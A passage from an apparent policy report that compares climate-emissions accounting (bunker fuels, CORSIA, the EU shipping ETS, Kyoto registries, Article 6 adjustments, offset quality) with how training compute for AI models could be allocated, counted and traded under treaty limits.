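The US AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was a version of a national minimum. It would have given most countries outside a group of close allies a flat allocation of imported chips through 2027. Each country's allocation was set at a total processing performance of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved American and allied cloud companies could have installed more chips in those countries under company-level limits, so the rule allocated chips partly by host country and partly by owner. In May 2025, just before the main requirements were due to take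 effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

Such a minimum would help countries with little compute today, but it would be large enough to matter for safety. At 40 per cent utilisation, 50,000 H100s take 58.5 days to perform 10^26 operations. Each of the roughly 160 countries without AI data centres could use such an allocation to train a model the size of D's six times a year.

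A per-run limit needs no base year, so it would treat a developer in Kenya and one in California alike. Past use would still matter, but only because a developer that had trained a model above the limit before it took effect would keep that model unless the treaty also covered existing models. Given today's distribution of chips, that developer would most likely be American or Chinese.

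## Activity with no national home: aviation and shipping fuels, and cross-border compute

The territorial principle works badly for ships and aircraft. A ship may load fuel in Singapore, burn most of it on the high seas and belong to a company in Greece. Inventory compilers call the fuel for international trips bunker fuel and list its emissions as a memo item, outside the national total. A flight from Paris to Nice counts toward France's total, while a flight from Paris to Rome goes into the memo item, whichever airline operates it.

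Kyoto's limits applied to national totals, so they didn't cover these emissions. Instead, Article 2.2 told industrialised countries to "pursue limitation and reduction" of them through two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for aircraft and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for ships, as UNFCCC's *Emissions resulting from fuel used for international transportation* (2001) records. Article 2.2 set no figure or deadline. The climate convention's scientific body has had the subject on its agenda since the 1990s, and both agencies were still sending it reports in June 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport*.

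International flights and voyages emit more than a billion tonnes of CO2 a year. That is roughly 3 per cent of the 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 that CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) projects for 2026, and slightly more than Japan emits. The Global Carbon Project projected that aviation's emissions would rise by 6.8 per cent in 2025, to above their pre-pandemic level, and that shipping's would stay flat. Infobae's *Las emisiones de CO2 de combustibles fósiles caerán un 0,4% en 2026* (2026) reports a projected fall of 1 per cent for each in 2026, when the conflict in Iran reduced oil use.

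### The eight options of 1996

Before Kyoto, the convention's scientific body considered eight ways to allocate these emissions. A paper by the secretariat, UNFCCC (1996), went through the difficulties of each. These are the options as they apply to ships:

| Option | Who gets the emissions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | The IMO isn't a party to the convention, so final responsibility is unclear |
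| 2 | Every country, in proportion to its national emissions | Distorts the totals of some countries, such as landlocked ones |
| 3 | The country that sells the fuel | Ships can buy fuel elsewhere |
| 4 | The country of the shipping company, the ship's registration or its operator | Countries of registration often have little to do with running the ship |
| 5 | The country of departure or arrival, or both | Needs fuel data for every leg |
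| 6 | The country where the cargo or passengers start or end their journey, or both | Nobody collects the data |
| 7 | The country of the cargo's owner or the passenger's origin | Cargo can change owner at sea |
| 8 | The country in whose national space the ship burns the fuel | Leaves out the high seas |

The secretariat marked the last four as less practical because of their data requirements or incomplete coverage.

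Suppose a Greek company's ship, registered in Panama, loads 1,000 tonnes of fuel in Singapore and later burns it on a voyage from India to the Netherlands. At the secretariat's figure of about 3,150 grams of CO2 per kilogram of fuel, the voyage emits 3,150 tonnes. If the ship burns a tenth of the fuel in territorial waters, four of the options give these results:

| Option | Result (t CO2) |
|---|---|
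| 3. Fuel sale | Singapore 3,150 |
| 4. Registration | Panama 3,150 |
| 5. Departure and arrival, shared | India 1,575; Netherlands 1,575 |
| 8. National space | Coastal states 315; nobody 2,835 |

Using the company's nationality in option 4 would move all 3,150 tonnes to Greece. Of the five countries named, only Greece and the Netherlands had Kyoto limits, so allocation by fuel sale or registration would have left all the voyage's emissions outside any limit.

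The choice mattered a great deal for some countries. In 1992, fuel sold to ships in the Netherlands produced about 33 million tonnes of CO2, more than four times the figure for Greece. Yet Greek owners had the largest share of the world's cargo fleet by tonnage, while the Netherlands was not among the 19 largest owners that the UNFCCC listed. CE Delft (2000), a Dutch consultancy, later calculated what the eight options would add to each country's assigned amount. With better data, countries could see what they stood to lose, but that wasn't enough to get them to agree on a rule.

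### CORSIA: counting by route and charging the airline

In 2016 ICAO's members adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), which avoids allocating emissions to countries. Airlines must buy offsets (credits for emission reductions elsewhere) to cover part of their emissions.

The scheme requires offsets for a flight only if the countries at both ends take part. If Germany takes part and the country at the other end of a route doesn't, airlines owe no offsets for flights in either direction, though they normally still have to report the emissions. Each airline reports to one country, generally the one that issued its operating certificate. That country checks the report but doesn't add the emissions to its own national total.

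The baseline has been 85 per cent of 2019 emissions since 2024. Until 2032, two formulas determine what an airline owes:

growth factor = (emissions on all covered routes − baseline) ÷ emissions on all covered routes

airline's offsets = its emissions on covered routes × growth factor

Suppose the covered routes produced 400 million tonnes in 2019 and produce 425 million now. The baseline is 340 million, so the growth factor is 85 ÷ 425 = 0.2. An airline that emits 5 million tonnes on those routes must offset 1 million, even if its own emissions haven't grown since 2019. From 2033, the airline's own growth will determine 15 per cent of the requirement.

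Participation is voluntary until the end of 2026. It then becomes compulsory for most countries with large aviation sectors, but the poorest countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries are exempt. When a country joins, its routes are added to both the current total and the 2019 baseline, much as a company adds the emissions of a business it buys to its base year. Airlines have until 31 January 2028 to settle their obligations for 2024 to 2026.

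CORSIA shows that regulators can assign responsibility for emissions without settling which country they belong to. Its weakness is that it excludes a route if the country at either end does not participate. Even on covered routes, an airline in the example does not have to offset four-fifths of its emissions.

### The EU's half of a voyage

The EU added shipping to its emissions trading system in 2024. The system covers cargo and passenger ships of 5,000 gross tonnage (a measure of volume) or more. Shipping companies surrender allowances for all emissions within EU ports and on voyages between them, and for half the emissions on voyages between an EU port and a port outside the EU. The share of these emissions that required allowances rose from 40 per cent for 2024 to 70 per cent for 2025 and 100 per cent from 2026.

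For the voyage from India, the company owes allowances for 1,575 tonnes, wherever it bought the fuel and whatever flag the ship flies. If the ship also unloads cargo in Greece, the company owes allowances for half of the 1,800 tonnes emitted before the Greek port and all of the 1,350 tonnes emitted after it, a total of 2,250. A stop just outside the EU could reduce the allowances owed, so the rule ignores container ships' stops at certain nearby transfer ports.

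A shipping company registered in the EU deals with the authority of its home country, and other shipping companies normally deal with the EU country where their ships have called most often. This rule determines which country supervises the company but doesn't add the emissions to that country's inventory total.

The split leaves the remaining half for the country at the other end to regulate. If India adopted the same rule, the two countries would count the whole voyage exactly once, but otherwise 1,575 tonnes remain outside any cap. The EU's directive requires the European Commission to examine whether to count more than half if the IMO hasn't adopted a comparable global measure by 2028.

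### The IMO Net-Zero Framework

The global measure would be the Net-Zero Framework. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) describes it as a planned new chapter of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. The framework would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85 per cent of shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Each ship would have its own account, so governments would not need to divide a voyage's emissions between countries.

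The version that governments approved in April 2025 limits emissions per unit of energy used, with two targets for each year. For 2028, the looser target is 4 per cent below the 2008 average and the stricter one is 17 per cent below. Suppose a ship still matches the 2008 average and its fuel causes 40,000 tonnes of CO2e a year. Its owner would pay $380 a tonne for the 1,600 tonnes above the looser target and $100 a tonne for the 5,200 between the two, a total of about $1.1 million. Ships that beat the stricter target would earn credits.

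Governments were due to adopt the IMO's Net-Zero Framework in October 2025, but under pressure from the United States they voted to adjourn for a year, and they did not reach an agreement in that time. The United States rejects any global carbon tax and proposes a voluntary reward scheme, while EU members and some Pacific islands want a compulsory levy, according to Tunagur and Saul in *Global Shipping Carbon Price Deal Unlikely as IMO Deadlock Persists*. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations also argued that MARPOL's air-pollution annex can't contain compulsory payments.

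The IMO's environment committee began meeting again on 30 November 2026 and kept negotiating on the day reserved for the adoption vote. By 3 December, the likely outcome was further talks in 2027 on a revised proposal that would reopen the emission targets and change the two-tier structure, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026). The start date would move from 2027 to 2029. The committee still had to approve its report on 4 December.

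That date leaves little time to spare. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026), the head of the IMO said that substantial changes would have to circulate for six months before adoption. PortNews puts entry into force 16 months after adoption. If governments agreed on a text in March 2027, the rules would therefore take effect in January 2029 at the earliest.

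### Compute that is hard to place

Some computing, like bunker fuel use, is hard to assign to one country, and each type below has real examples. No source discussed here applies the 1996 options to these types, so the comparison is an inference.

In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on machines in five countries. Thirty contributors supplied the chips, with at most 14 servers of eight H100s working at once. Training on a trillion tokens took 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND formula. That is six times the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval, but an equal share for each contributor would be 2 × 10^21, well below the threshold. The 112 chips together are seven times the treaty's limit of 16 H100s, but each server is below it.

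Scher and Thiergart suggest that regulators could keep a training run in one place by limiting how much data flows in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. A group could still answer users' questions but could not exchange training updates with other groups. The limit would have to be tight, because Prime Intellect reported cutting the traffic between its training sites by a factor of about 400.

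Compute is harder to trace when it comes from a volunteer network than from a fixed list of contributors. Anyone with suitable chips could contribute to INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect released in 2025. The volunteers' machines generated answers, which the company used to train the model on its own cluster. A volunteer may not know how large the run is or which countries the other machines are in. The organisation coordinating the network is better placed to report the total, as a shipping company is for its ships.

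Remote use can put the chips and the developer in different countries, as in the earlier example of chips in Malaysia. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia through a local telecoms company. A rule modelled on fuel sales would assign responsibility to the seller's country, which is the United States because Nvidia is American. That would put responsibility where export controls apply, but the seller can't know how many operations the chips later perform.

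Special legal status can prevent a country from inspecting a data centre on its own territory. Estonia keeps government data on its own servers in Luxembourg, at a site that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. This "data embassy" holds backups and doesn't train models. But in April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies run data centres there under foreign law. A ledger that assigns compute to the host country would count those operations as Saudi Arabia's, even though it might have no right to check them.

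Emissions inventories make a related exception for the fuel that countries' forces use in multilateral military operations. Reviewers check how countries have separated this fuel, according to GHG Management Institute's *International Bunker Fuels and Multilateral Operation*. An AI laboratory run jointly by several governments could ask for similar treatment. Exempting it from a compute limit would be dangerous, since it might train the largest models.

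The host-country rule cannot assign compute in orbit to any country. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100 and used it to train a very small language model on Shakespeare's works. No country owns the space the satellite passes through, so option 8 would leave out its operations. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves jurisdiction over a satellite with the country that registers it, which resembles allocation by a ship's flag. One H100 running at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in a year, so Starcloud's satellite falls far short of a limit of 10^26, though a constellation of thousands could reach it.

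The table shows where three rules would place the operations in each case.

| Case | Host country | Chip owner's country | Developer's or user's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Five countries | Several | United States |
| INTELLECT-2's volunteers | Wherever they are | Wherever they are | United States |
| INF Tech's rented chips | Indonesia | Indonesia | China |
| Estonia's data embassy | Luxembourg | Estonia | Estonia |
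| Starcloud's satellite | None | United States | United States |

Only the last column has a single country in every row. But that column would also be blank for a volunteer network with no company behind it.

### National ledgers, a 50/50 split or one register

How much compute goes uncounted depends on which countries keep ledgers. Suppose a developer in country A trains a model with 10^26 operations, of which 4 × 10^25 run in A and 3 × 10^25 in each of countries B and G. The table shows how many operations would go uncounted if one country kept no ledger, in units of 10^25 FLOP. Under the split, the host country and the developer's country each count half.

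| Rule | G stays out | A stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Host country counts | 3 | 4 |
| Developer's country counts | 0 | 10 |
| 50/50 split | 1.5 | 7 |
| CORSIA's rule, where both countries must take part | 3 | 10 |
| One register, with reports from hosts and developer | 0 | 4 |

The 50/50 split always falls halfway between the first two rules, so it limits the damage from choosing the wrong one but never does better than both. It is even less suitable for a limit on individual runs, because no ledger would contain the full 10^26 operations. With all three countries taking part, A would record 7 × 10^25 and B and G 1.5 × 10^25 each. Halving works for the EU's shipping rule because a company that owes half as many allowances pays half as much.

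A single register for the whole sector leaves the least compute uncounted. It would list each run once, and both the host countries and the developer's country would report to it, so one report could fill a gap left by another. The zero in the table depends on the developer's honesty because nobody inspects the chips in G. As with small data centres, exempting small contributors could also leave a whole run uncounted, as it would have with INTELLECT-1.

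The IMO's experience suggests that countries could take years to agree on such a register. The IMO has 176 member states, and a dispute over payments has held up its whole framework. Scher and colleagues would give control to a small executive council, initially the United States and China, partly because fewer parties can change the rules faster. A small council is more realistic for AI than for shipping, since most of the chips are in or controlled from those two countries. But they still want nearly every country to join. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps two years before someone else caught up.

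A government can also act alone, as the EU did with shipping. The EU counts half of the emissions from a voyage between an EU port and a foreign one, but for AI it can count all of the compute. The EU AI Act applies when a provider places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the provider is based elsewhere, much as the shipping rule applies when a foreign ship calls at an EU port. The European Commission then applies its threshold to the compute of the whole training run, including any part that took place in Indonesia or in orbit. The Act does not cover a developer that keeps its model for internal use outside the EU or sells it only in other markets.

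## Double counting and transfers between ledgers

Climate rules let companies and countries trade emissions cuts, because limits cost less to meet when those who can cut cheaply sell to those who can't. Each sale has to change the buyer's and seller's ledgers by the same amount. If only one ledger changes, both may count the same tonne, which is called double counting. The overlap between Scopes 1, 2 and 3 isn't double counting in this sense, because the rules intend it.

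### Double issuance, double use and double claiming

Double issuance means two credits exist for one reduction. One cause, according to Ecologic Institute's *Funding climate-friendly soil management*, is double registration, when a project signs up with two crediting programmes and earns credits from both. Overlaps between different projects are harder to see. A charity that hands out efficient stoves may earn credits for trees that villagers no longer cut, while a forest project earns credits for the same trees.

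Double use means one credit counts toward two targets. Hungary nearly caused this in 2010. Hungarian companies had handed in UN credits to meet their EU ETS obligations, and the government then sold about 2 million of these credits for use outside the EU. Some reappeared on a Paris exchange, where another European company could have bought them and handed them in again.

Double claiming involves only one credit, but two parties count the same reduction. *Addressing the risk of double counting emission reductions under the UNFCCC* (Schneider, Kollmuss and Lazarus, 2015) defines it as counting a reduction both in an emissions inventory and in units. The Carbon Offset Guide, an online handbook, gives the example of an energy-efficiency project that earns credits for cutting emissions at a power plant with its own target. Suppose the project cuts the plant's emissions by 50,000 tonnes. The plant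 uses the cut to meet its target, and the buyer uses the credits to emit another 50,000 tonnes. Together they have claimed 100,000 tonnes of reductions, twice what the project achieved.

### Serial numbers and the transaction log

Under the Kyoto Protocol, each country kept its units in a national registry, an electronic system of accounts much like a bank's. Every unit stood for one tonne of CO2e and had a serial number that identified its country of origin, type and commitment period. The UNFCCC secretariat ran the International Transaction Log, which connected the registries.

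If Poland sold 1,000 units to Germany, Poland's registry sent the proposed transfer to the log. The log checked that the units existed, that Poland held them and that nobody had retired or cancelled them. The transfer took effect only if the units passed these checks and Germany's registry accepted them. This prevented a country from selling the same unit to two buyers, or selling one it had already used to meet its Kyoto target.

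Another rule prevented double claiming under Joint Implementation (JI), which gave credits to projects in countries that had Kyoto limits. When a Ukrainian project earned a credit, Ukraine's registry created it by relabelling a unit from the country's assigned amount, so Ukraine's budget shrank by one tonne for each credit it exported. Projects in developing countries earned credits under a separate scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which needed no such deduction because the host countries had no Kyoto limits.

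EU allowances worked in a similar way from 2008 to 2012, when governments created them by relabelling Kyoto units. If a German power company bought 1,000 allowances from a Polish one, 1,000 Kyoto units also moved from Poland to Germany, which raised Germany's budget by 1,000 tonnes. If the company then emitted another 1,000 tonnes, Germany's inventory rose by the same amount. Without the transfer of Kyoto units, Germany's inventory would have risen without any increase in its budget, even though the company had paid for the emissions.

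The log could only enforce Kyoto's definition of a used unit. Companies had already used Hungary's credits to comply with the EU ETS, but Hungary hadn't retired them under Kyoto, so the log treated them as valid. The European Commission later changed its registry rules to prevent a repeat. The log also couldn't detect whether two projects had earned credits for the same trees, since each credit would have had a different serial number.

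### Corresponding adjustments

The Paris Agreement has no assigned amounts to transfer, so countries adjust their reported emissions instead. When one country sells an emission reduction to another, both make matching entries in their accounts, called a corresponding adjustment. The seller raises its reported emissions by the amount it sold, and the buyer lowers its own by the same amount.

Suppose two countries each emit 100 Mt in a year, and one sells the other 10 Mt of reductions. The seller would have emitted 110 Mt without the projects that produced those reductions, so its 100 Mt already includes them.

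| | Actual emissions (Mt) | Both adjust | Only the buyer adjusts | Only the seller adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 100 | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| Buyer | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 190 | 210 |

If both countries adjust, their balances add up to the 200 Mt they emitted. If only the buyer adjusts, the balances leave out 10 Mt. Each country could then meet a target of 100 Mt while the two together emitted 210 Mt, because the buyer could emit 110 Mt and report 100 Mt.

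The seller's entry normally comes first. According to Mondaq's *Article 6 of the Paris Agreement decoded*, the duty to adjust begins with the "first transfer", when the host country releases an authorised reduction from its account. The buyer subtracts the reduction when using it. Until then, the combined balance is too high, as in the last column, but this is safer for the climate than a balance that is too low.

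Single-year targets complicate the calculation. If a country with a 2030 target sells 50 Mt of reductions between 2021 and 2030 but only 2 Mt of that in 2030, adjusting for that year's sales alone would leave out 48 Mt. The accounting rules adopted in Glasgow, in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties*, allow the country to adjust by its yearly average instead, which is 5 Mt here. That still leaves 45 Mt out of the 2030 calculation. The other method in the rules is to set a multi-year emissions path or budget and adjust every year's figure, which is closer to Kyoto's five-year budgets.

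### Article 6 transfers in late 2026

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement governs these trades. By the end of June 2026, countries had signed 112 bilateral agreements and transferred about 28 million of the roughly 63 million tonnes of reductions issued, according to Climate Focus' *Carbon Markets 2026 H1* (2026). The transfers equal less than 0.1 per cent of one year's fossil CO2 emissions.

One working example is a fleet of more than 2,000 electric buses in Bangkok. By April 2026, Switzerland's registry had recorded 49,717 tonnes of reductions from the buses for 2023 and 2024, according to a company announcement in Nation Thailand's *New ITMO issuances for NDC use* (2026). Thailand has agreed to add the tonnes it transfers to its emissions balance. Switzerland requires the buyer to cancel 2 per cent of the units, so the adjusted accounts should slightly overstate the two countries' emissions.

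Unlike Kyoto's log, the Paris system mainly checks transfers after they happen. Governments track transfers in their own registries and report them to the UNFCCC, which compares the reports. In November 2025, the UNFCCC had information on 39 cooperative arrangements, but only four countries had filed annual data and only one the fuller biennial information. UNFCCC's *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6* (2025) reports that the first reviews found inconsistencies in how countries described their method for corresponding adjustments. The secretariat had started to automate comparing the data but lacked the money to finish the main reporting platform.

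The UNFCCC presented the first version of an international registry for countries without their own on 17 November 2026, at the COP31 climate summit in Antalya. Báo Mới's *Ra mắt hệ thống đăng ký quốc tế theo Điều 6.2* (2026) reports that countries will have training and trials in 2027 before getting access to the live system. Later versions will link to national registries. Governments at the summit disagreed over who should pay for registries and reviews, and several developing countries feared that new charges would keep them out, according to allAfrica's *Les négociations sur les mécanismes de coopération carbone en quête de consensus* (2026).

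Article 6 also created a UN crediting scheme to replace the CDM. It approved its first credits in February 2026, for a cookstove programme in Myanmar, but many older projects have failed to transfer to it. Fastmarkets' *Host country approvals narrow PACM pipeline* reports that 1,097 of 1,512 projects lacked the required approval from their host governments after the 30 June deadline.

### Credits for reductions that didn't happen

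Matching entries can't make a false reduction real. In the example above, suppose the seller would have emitted 100 Mt even without the projects. If its target is 100 Mt, the adjustment puts it 10 Mt over, and it has to make a real cut elsewhere. If its target is 130 Mt, it can add the 10 Mt and still comply without cutting anything. In that case, the buyer's extra 10 Mt raises world emissions by 10 Mt, even though both sets of accounts are correct.

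Joint Implementation had this weakness because Russia and Ukraine had large surpluses of Kyoto units. They lost almost nothing by giving up a unit for each credit they exported, so they had little reason to check that the projects were real. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, judged that about three-quarters of JI credits probably didn't represent additional reductions, meaning cuts that wouldn't have happened without the scheme. They estimated that the credits may have raised global emissions by about 600 Mt. Of the six largest project types they examined closely, only nitrous oxide destruction at nitric acid plants was of high quality overall. National governments supervised 97 per cent of JI projects themselves, according to Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*.

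Some projects even produced more waste gas so they could earn credits for destroying it. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, compared how much waste gas Russian chemical plants produced before and after they could earn credits for extra production. HFC-23 is a by-product of making refrigerants, and under Kyoto's first-period values, destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits, worth €117,000 at an illustrative price of €10 each. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then increased gas production to unprecedented levels.

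A study of 19 HFC-23 projects under the CDM found that some received too many credits and others too few, and that these errors may have cancelled out, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

The broadest evidence comes from *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues, 2024), which combined 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects with 51 studies of similar work done without credits. The projects accounted for almost 1 billion tonnes of credits, a fifth of all those issued. Less than 16 per cent of the credits represented real reductions. The share was 68 per cent for HFC-23 projects, 25 per cent for avoided deforestation, 16 per cent for destroying sulphur hexafluoride and 11 per cent for cookstoves. Wind power and improved forest management showed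 no statistically significant reductions.

These results may not hold for the other four-fifths of credits, and people may use stoves differently when they are given out without credits. But credits would weaken a cap even if a much larger share were real. If companies under a cap of 1,000 Mt use 100 Mt of outside credits and 16 per cent are real, emissions end up 84 Mt higher than the cap alone would have allowed, or 40 Mt higher if 60 per cent are real.

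The new UN scheme uses more cautious assumptions. Some developing countries at COP31 objected that applying several of them in a row could leave projects with too few credits to be viable, according to UA.News' *COP31 draft decision calls for review of UN carbon market rules*.

A compute cap could avoid the problem by excluding all outside credits. Credits for compute that a developer decided not to use would be especially unreliable, since anyone could claim to have cancelled a large training run.

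### The EU registry thefts

Thieves also stole allowances from accounts in the EU's ledger. In January 2010, fake emails tricked companies into revealing their registry passwords, and thieves took about 250,000 allowances. The Romanian branch of Holcim, a cement company, lost 1.6 million that November. In January 2011, a bomb threat emptied the offices of the Czech registry, and 475,000 allowances disappeared from a trading company's account. The European Commission halted transfers across the EU on 19 January and let national registries reopen from early February, once they had shown adequate security.

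The thefts didn't create new allowances, so the cap was unaffected and every serial number stayed unique. But the registries had recorded the wrong owners, and innocent buyers couldn't tell whether they held stolen allowances. The EU later moved all accounts into a single registry, required a second person to approve transfers, and delayed them by 26 hours. It also let buyers who had acted in good faith keep stolen allowances.

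That last rule would be dangerous for compute, because a buyer could use a stolen quota to train a model before anyone noticed. A delay would be easier to copy. Even a week's wait would matter little to a developer planning a 58.5-day run, and it would give the owner time to notice the theft.

### What counts as a compute transfer

None of the treaty proposals discussed in earlier sections includes tradable compute quotas, so the rest of this comparison is inference. Three kinds of deal could look like transfers:

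- **Selling an unused quota.** The buyer gets permission to perform more operations. The seller's limit falls and the buyer's rises by the same amount, as with Kyoto units.
- **Renting chips.** The supplier performs operations for a customer. The ledger has to record who performed them and whose model they trained.
- **Selling synthetic data.** The operations took place before the sale, and the supplier can sell the same data again. The buyer receives a product of the compute but no permission to use more.

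In the worked case, D's model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A ledger could count this compute only once by giving each block of operations a serial number and requiring two matching entries, one from the company that performed the operations and one in the model's account. The amounts are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Block | Performed by | Entry in the model's account | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | D | Training on own chips | 6 |
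| B-1 | C | Training on rented chips | 4 |
| E-1 | E | Bought synthetic data | 1 |
| Total | | | 11 |

If C and D both reported the joint site's work as their own, the ledger would receive two entries for block B-1 and reject one. Such double reporting is the compute version of double issuance. Without serial numbers, both entries would count and the total would be 15.

Block E-1 needs a different rule. If E sells the block's data to four other developers, the block should appear in all five models' accounts but count only once in any total of the operations companies performed. The serial number lets a regulator do both, as long as nobody adds up the models' accounts to get a national total.

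If customers rather than suppliers are responsible for rented compute, a yearly cap on each company needs corresponding adjustments. The supplier, C, would subtract the 4 units it rented out, and the customer, D, would add them.

| | Performed | Both adjust | Only C adjusts | Only D adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 11 | 11 | 7 | 15 |

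A missing entry by the customer hides 4 × 10^25 operations, whereas under Article 6 it is a missing entry by the seller that hides emissions. The safest rule would leave the operations in C's account until D has accepted them, just as a Kyoto transfer needed the receiving registry's consent. E's unit should stay with E, because otherwise five buyers could each add it while E subtracted it only once.

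### Tradable quotas and limits on holdings

Suppose a law gives each of ten developers a quota of 10^25 operations for the year. If they can trade quotas, one developer could buy the other nine quotas and train a model with 10^26 operations. That is ten times the most any developer could use to train a model that year without trading, even though the total quota is the same.

Trading could easily leave one developer with all the quotas. If nine small developers each expect to earn $20 million from their quotas, and a large developer expects to earn $500 million from one very large model, the large developer can offer each of the nine $30 million. Everyone gains from the sale, and the buyer has $230 million left before its computing costs. The greater the advantage of large models over small ones, the more strongly the market pushes quotas toward a single buyer.

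Emissions systems do limit trading, but mostly for other reasons. Kyoto required each country to hold back a reserve equal to the lower of 90 per cent of its assigned amount or five times its latest reviewed annual emissions, to stop it selling units it would need. Kenya has capped its exports of emission reductions at 10 million tonnes through 2030, according to Carbon Pulse's *Kenya sets 10-mln ITMO cap for Article 6 transfers through 2030* (2026). Both rules restrict sellers, but a compute regime would mainly need to restrict buyers.

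California's emissions trading system comes closer. To stop traders from cornering the market, it has limited the allowances that one group of related companies can hold:

holding limit = 2.5 million + 2.5% × (annual allowance budget − 25 million)

With an annual budget of 300 million allowances, the limit on a company's holdings is about 9.4 million. Companies can hold more if they need the allowances to cover their own emissions, so the rule doesn't stop a large refinery from emitting a lot. A compute rule would have to drop that exemption, since it is meant to prevent companies from using large quotas.

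With a holding limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, at least four separate companies would have to share the total of 10^26, and no company could use more than 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model on one year's quota. The limit would have to cover subsidiaries and count quota already used that year. Otherwise a developer could use up 3 × 10^25 operations and buy the same amount again.

Developers could still get around the annual quota. Two companies could pool their quotas for one model, or a developer could start a run in mid-November and finish it in mid-February, using 3 × 10^25 operations from each year's quota. At the speed of the site in country B, this run would take about 88 days and produce a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations.

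A per-run limit closes both gaps because it counts all the compute used to train a model, whichever company used it and in whichever year. This would let governments allow quota trading with much less risk. If the per-run limit were 3 × 10^25, a developer that bought every quota could train three models of that size, but it couldn't use the combined quota for one run of 10^26. The main purpose of a holding limit would then be to stop one company from buying up the compute its competitors need.

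## Reconciling site, company and national totals

Serial numbers and matching entries prevent the same tonne from being claimed in two ledgers, but they don't reveal emissions that nobody reported. To find those, inventory compilers recalculate a total from different data and look for the cause of any difference.

### Why facility reports don't add up to a national total

The United States has had two sets of greenhouse gas figures since 2010. EPA built the national inventory mostly from national data such as fuel use. It also ran the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which collects reports from individual sites. Over 8,000 facilities and suppliers reported for 2023, covering 85 to 90 per cent of US emissions, according to EPA's *GHGRP and the U.S. Inventory of Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks*.

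Only about half of US emissions come from the reporting sites themselves. The other reports come from suppliers of fuels and industrial gases, which report what their customers will emit, so adding up all the reports would count some tonnes twice. If a gas supplier reports 10 million tonnes (Mt) of emissions from the gas it sells, and a power station that burns some of that gas reports 3 Mt, the reports total 13 Mt, but the gas produces only 10 Mt.

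EPA's *GHG Emissions by Industry* (2015) explains the other differences. Most sites that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year don't report, which matters for industries with many small sites, such as landfills and glassworks. Farms and forests don't report at all. Facilities may also use their own emission factors where the inventory uses the IPCC's defaults.

Some differences arise only because the same emissions are put in different categories. Suppose a cement works emits 600,000 tonnes from limestone and 400,000 from fuel. The facility programme lists all 1 million under cement, while the inventory lists 600,000 under cement and the rest under energy. The national total is the same either way, but the two cement figures differ by 400,000 tonnes. A works that measures CO2 in its chimney may not be able to separate the two sources.

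### The reference approach

The IPCC has countries check their CO2 from fuel by calculating it twice. The sectoral approach adds up the fuel that power stations, factories, vehicles and households burn. The reference approach ignores the users and starts from the country's fuel supply:

apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − fuel for international transport − increase in stocks

Suppose a country mines 1,000 petajoules of coal, imports 400, exports 200 and adds 50 to its stockpiles, which leaves 1,150 petajoules for domestic use. The inventory compiler multiplies that total by the fuel's carbon content and subtracts the carbon that ends up in products such as plastics.

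| | Coal (petajoules) | CO2 at 94.6 tonnes per terajoule (Mt) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference approach: 1,000 + 400 − 200 − 50 | 1,150 | 108.8 |
| Sectoral approach: power stations 900, industry 210, households 20 | 1,130 | 106.9 |
| Difference | 20 | 1.9 |

The two totals differ by 1.8 per cent. The IPCC's 2006 guidelines say the gap is typically 5 per cent or less, and a larger one needs an explanation. Common causes are fuel lost in distribution, poor data on stockpiles and different assumptions about how much energy a tonne of coal contains.

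The check covers CO2 from fuel but not, for example, methane from cattle, and it doesn't identify which sector's figure is wrong. Both approaches also use some of the same national energy statistics, so the check can miss errors in them. If an unlicensed mine sells coal for cash and neither side records the sale, both totals will be too low but will still agree.

### The gap in China's figures

China's statistics once failed a similar test. *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) calculated the country's CO2 emissions for 2010 from two sets of official energy data. The national statistics gave about 7.7 billion tonnes, while the provinces' statistics added up to about 9.1 billion. The difference of 1.4 billion tonnes was 18 per cent of the national figure and roughly equal to Japan's annual emissions.

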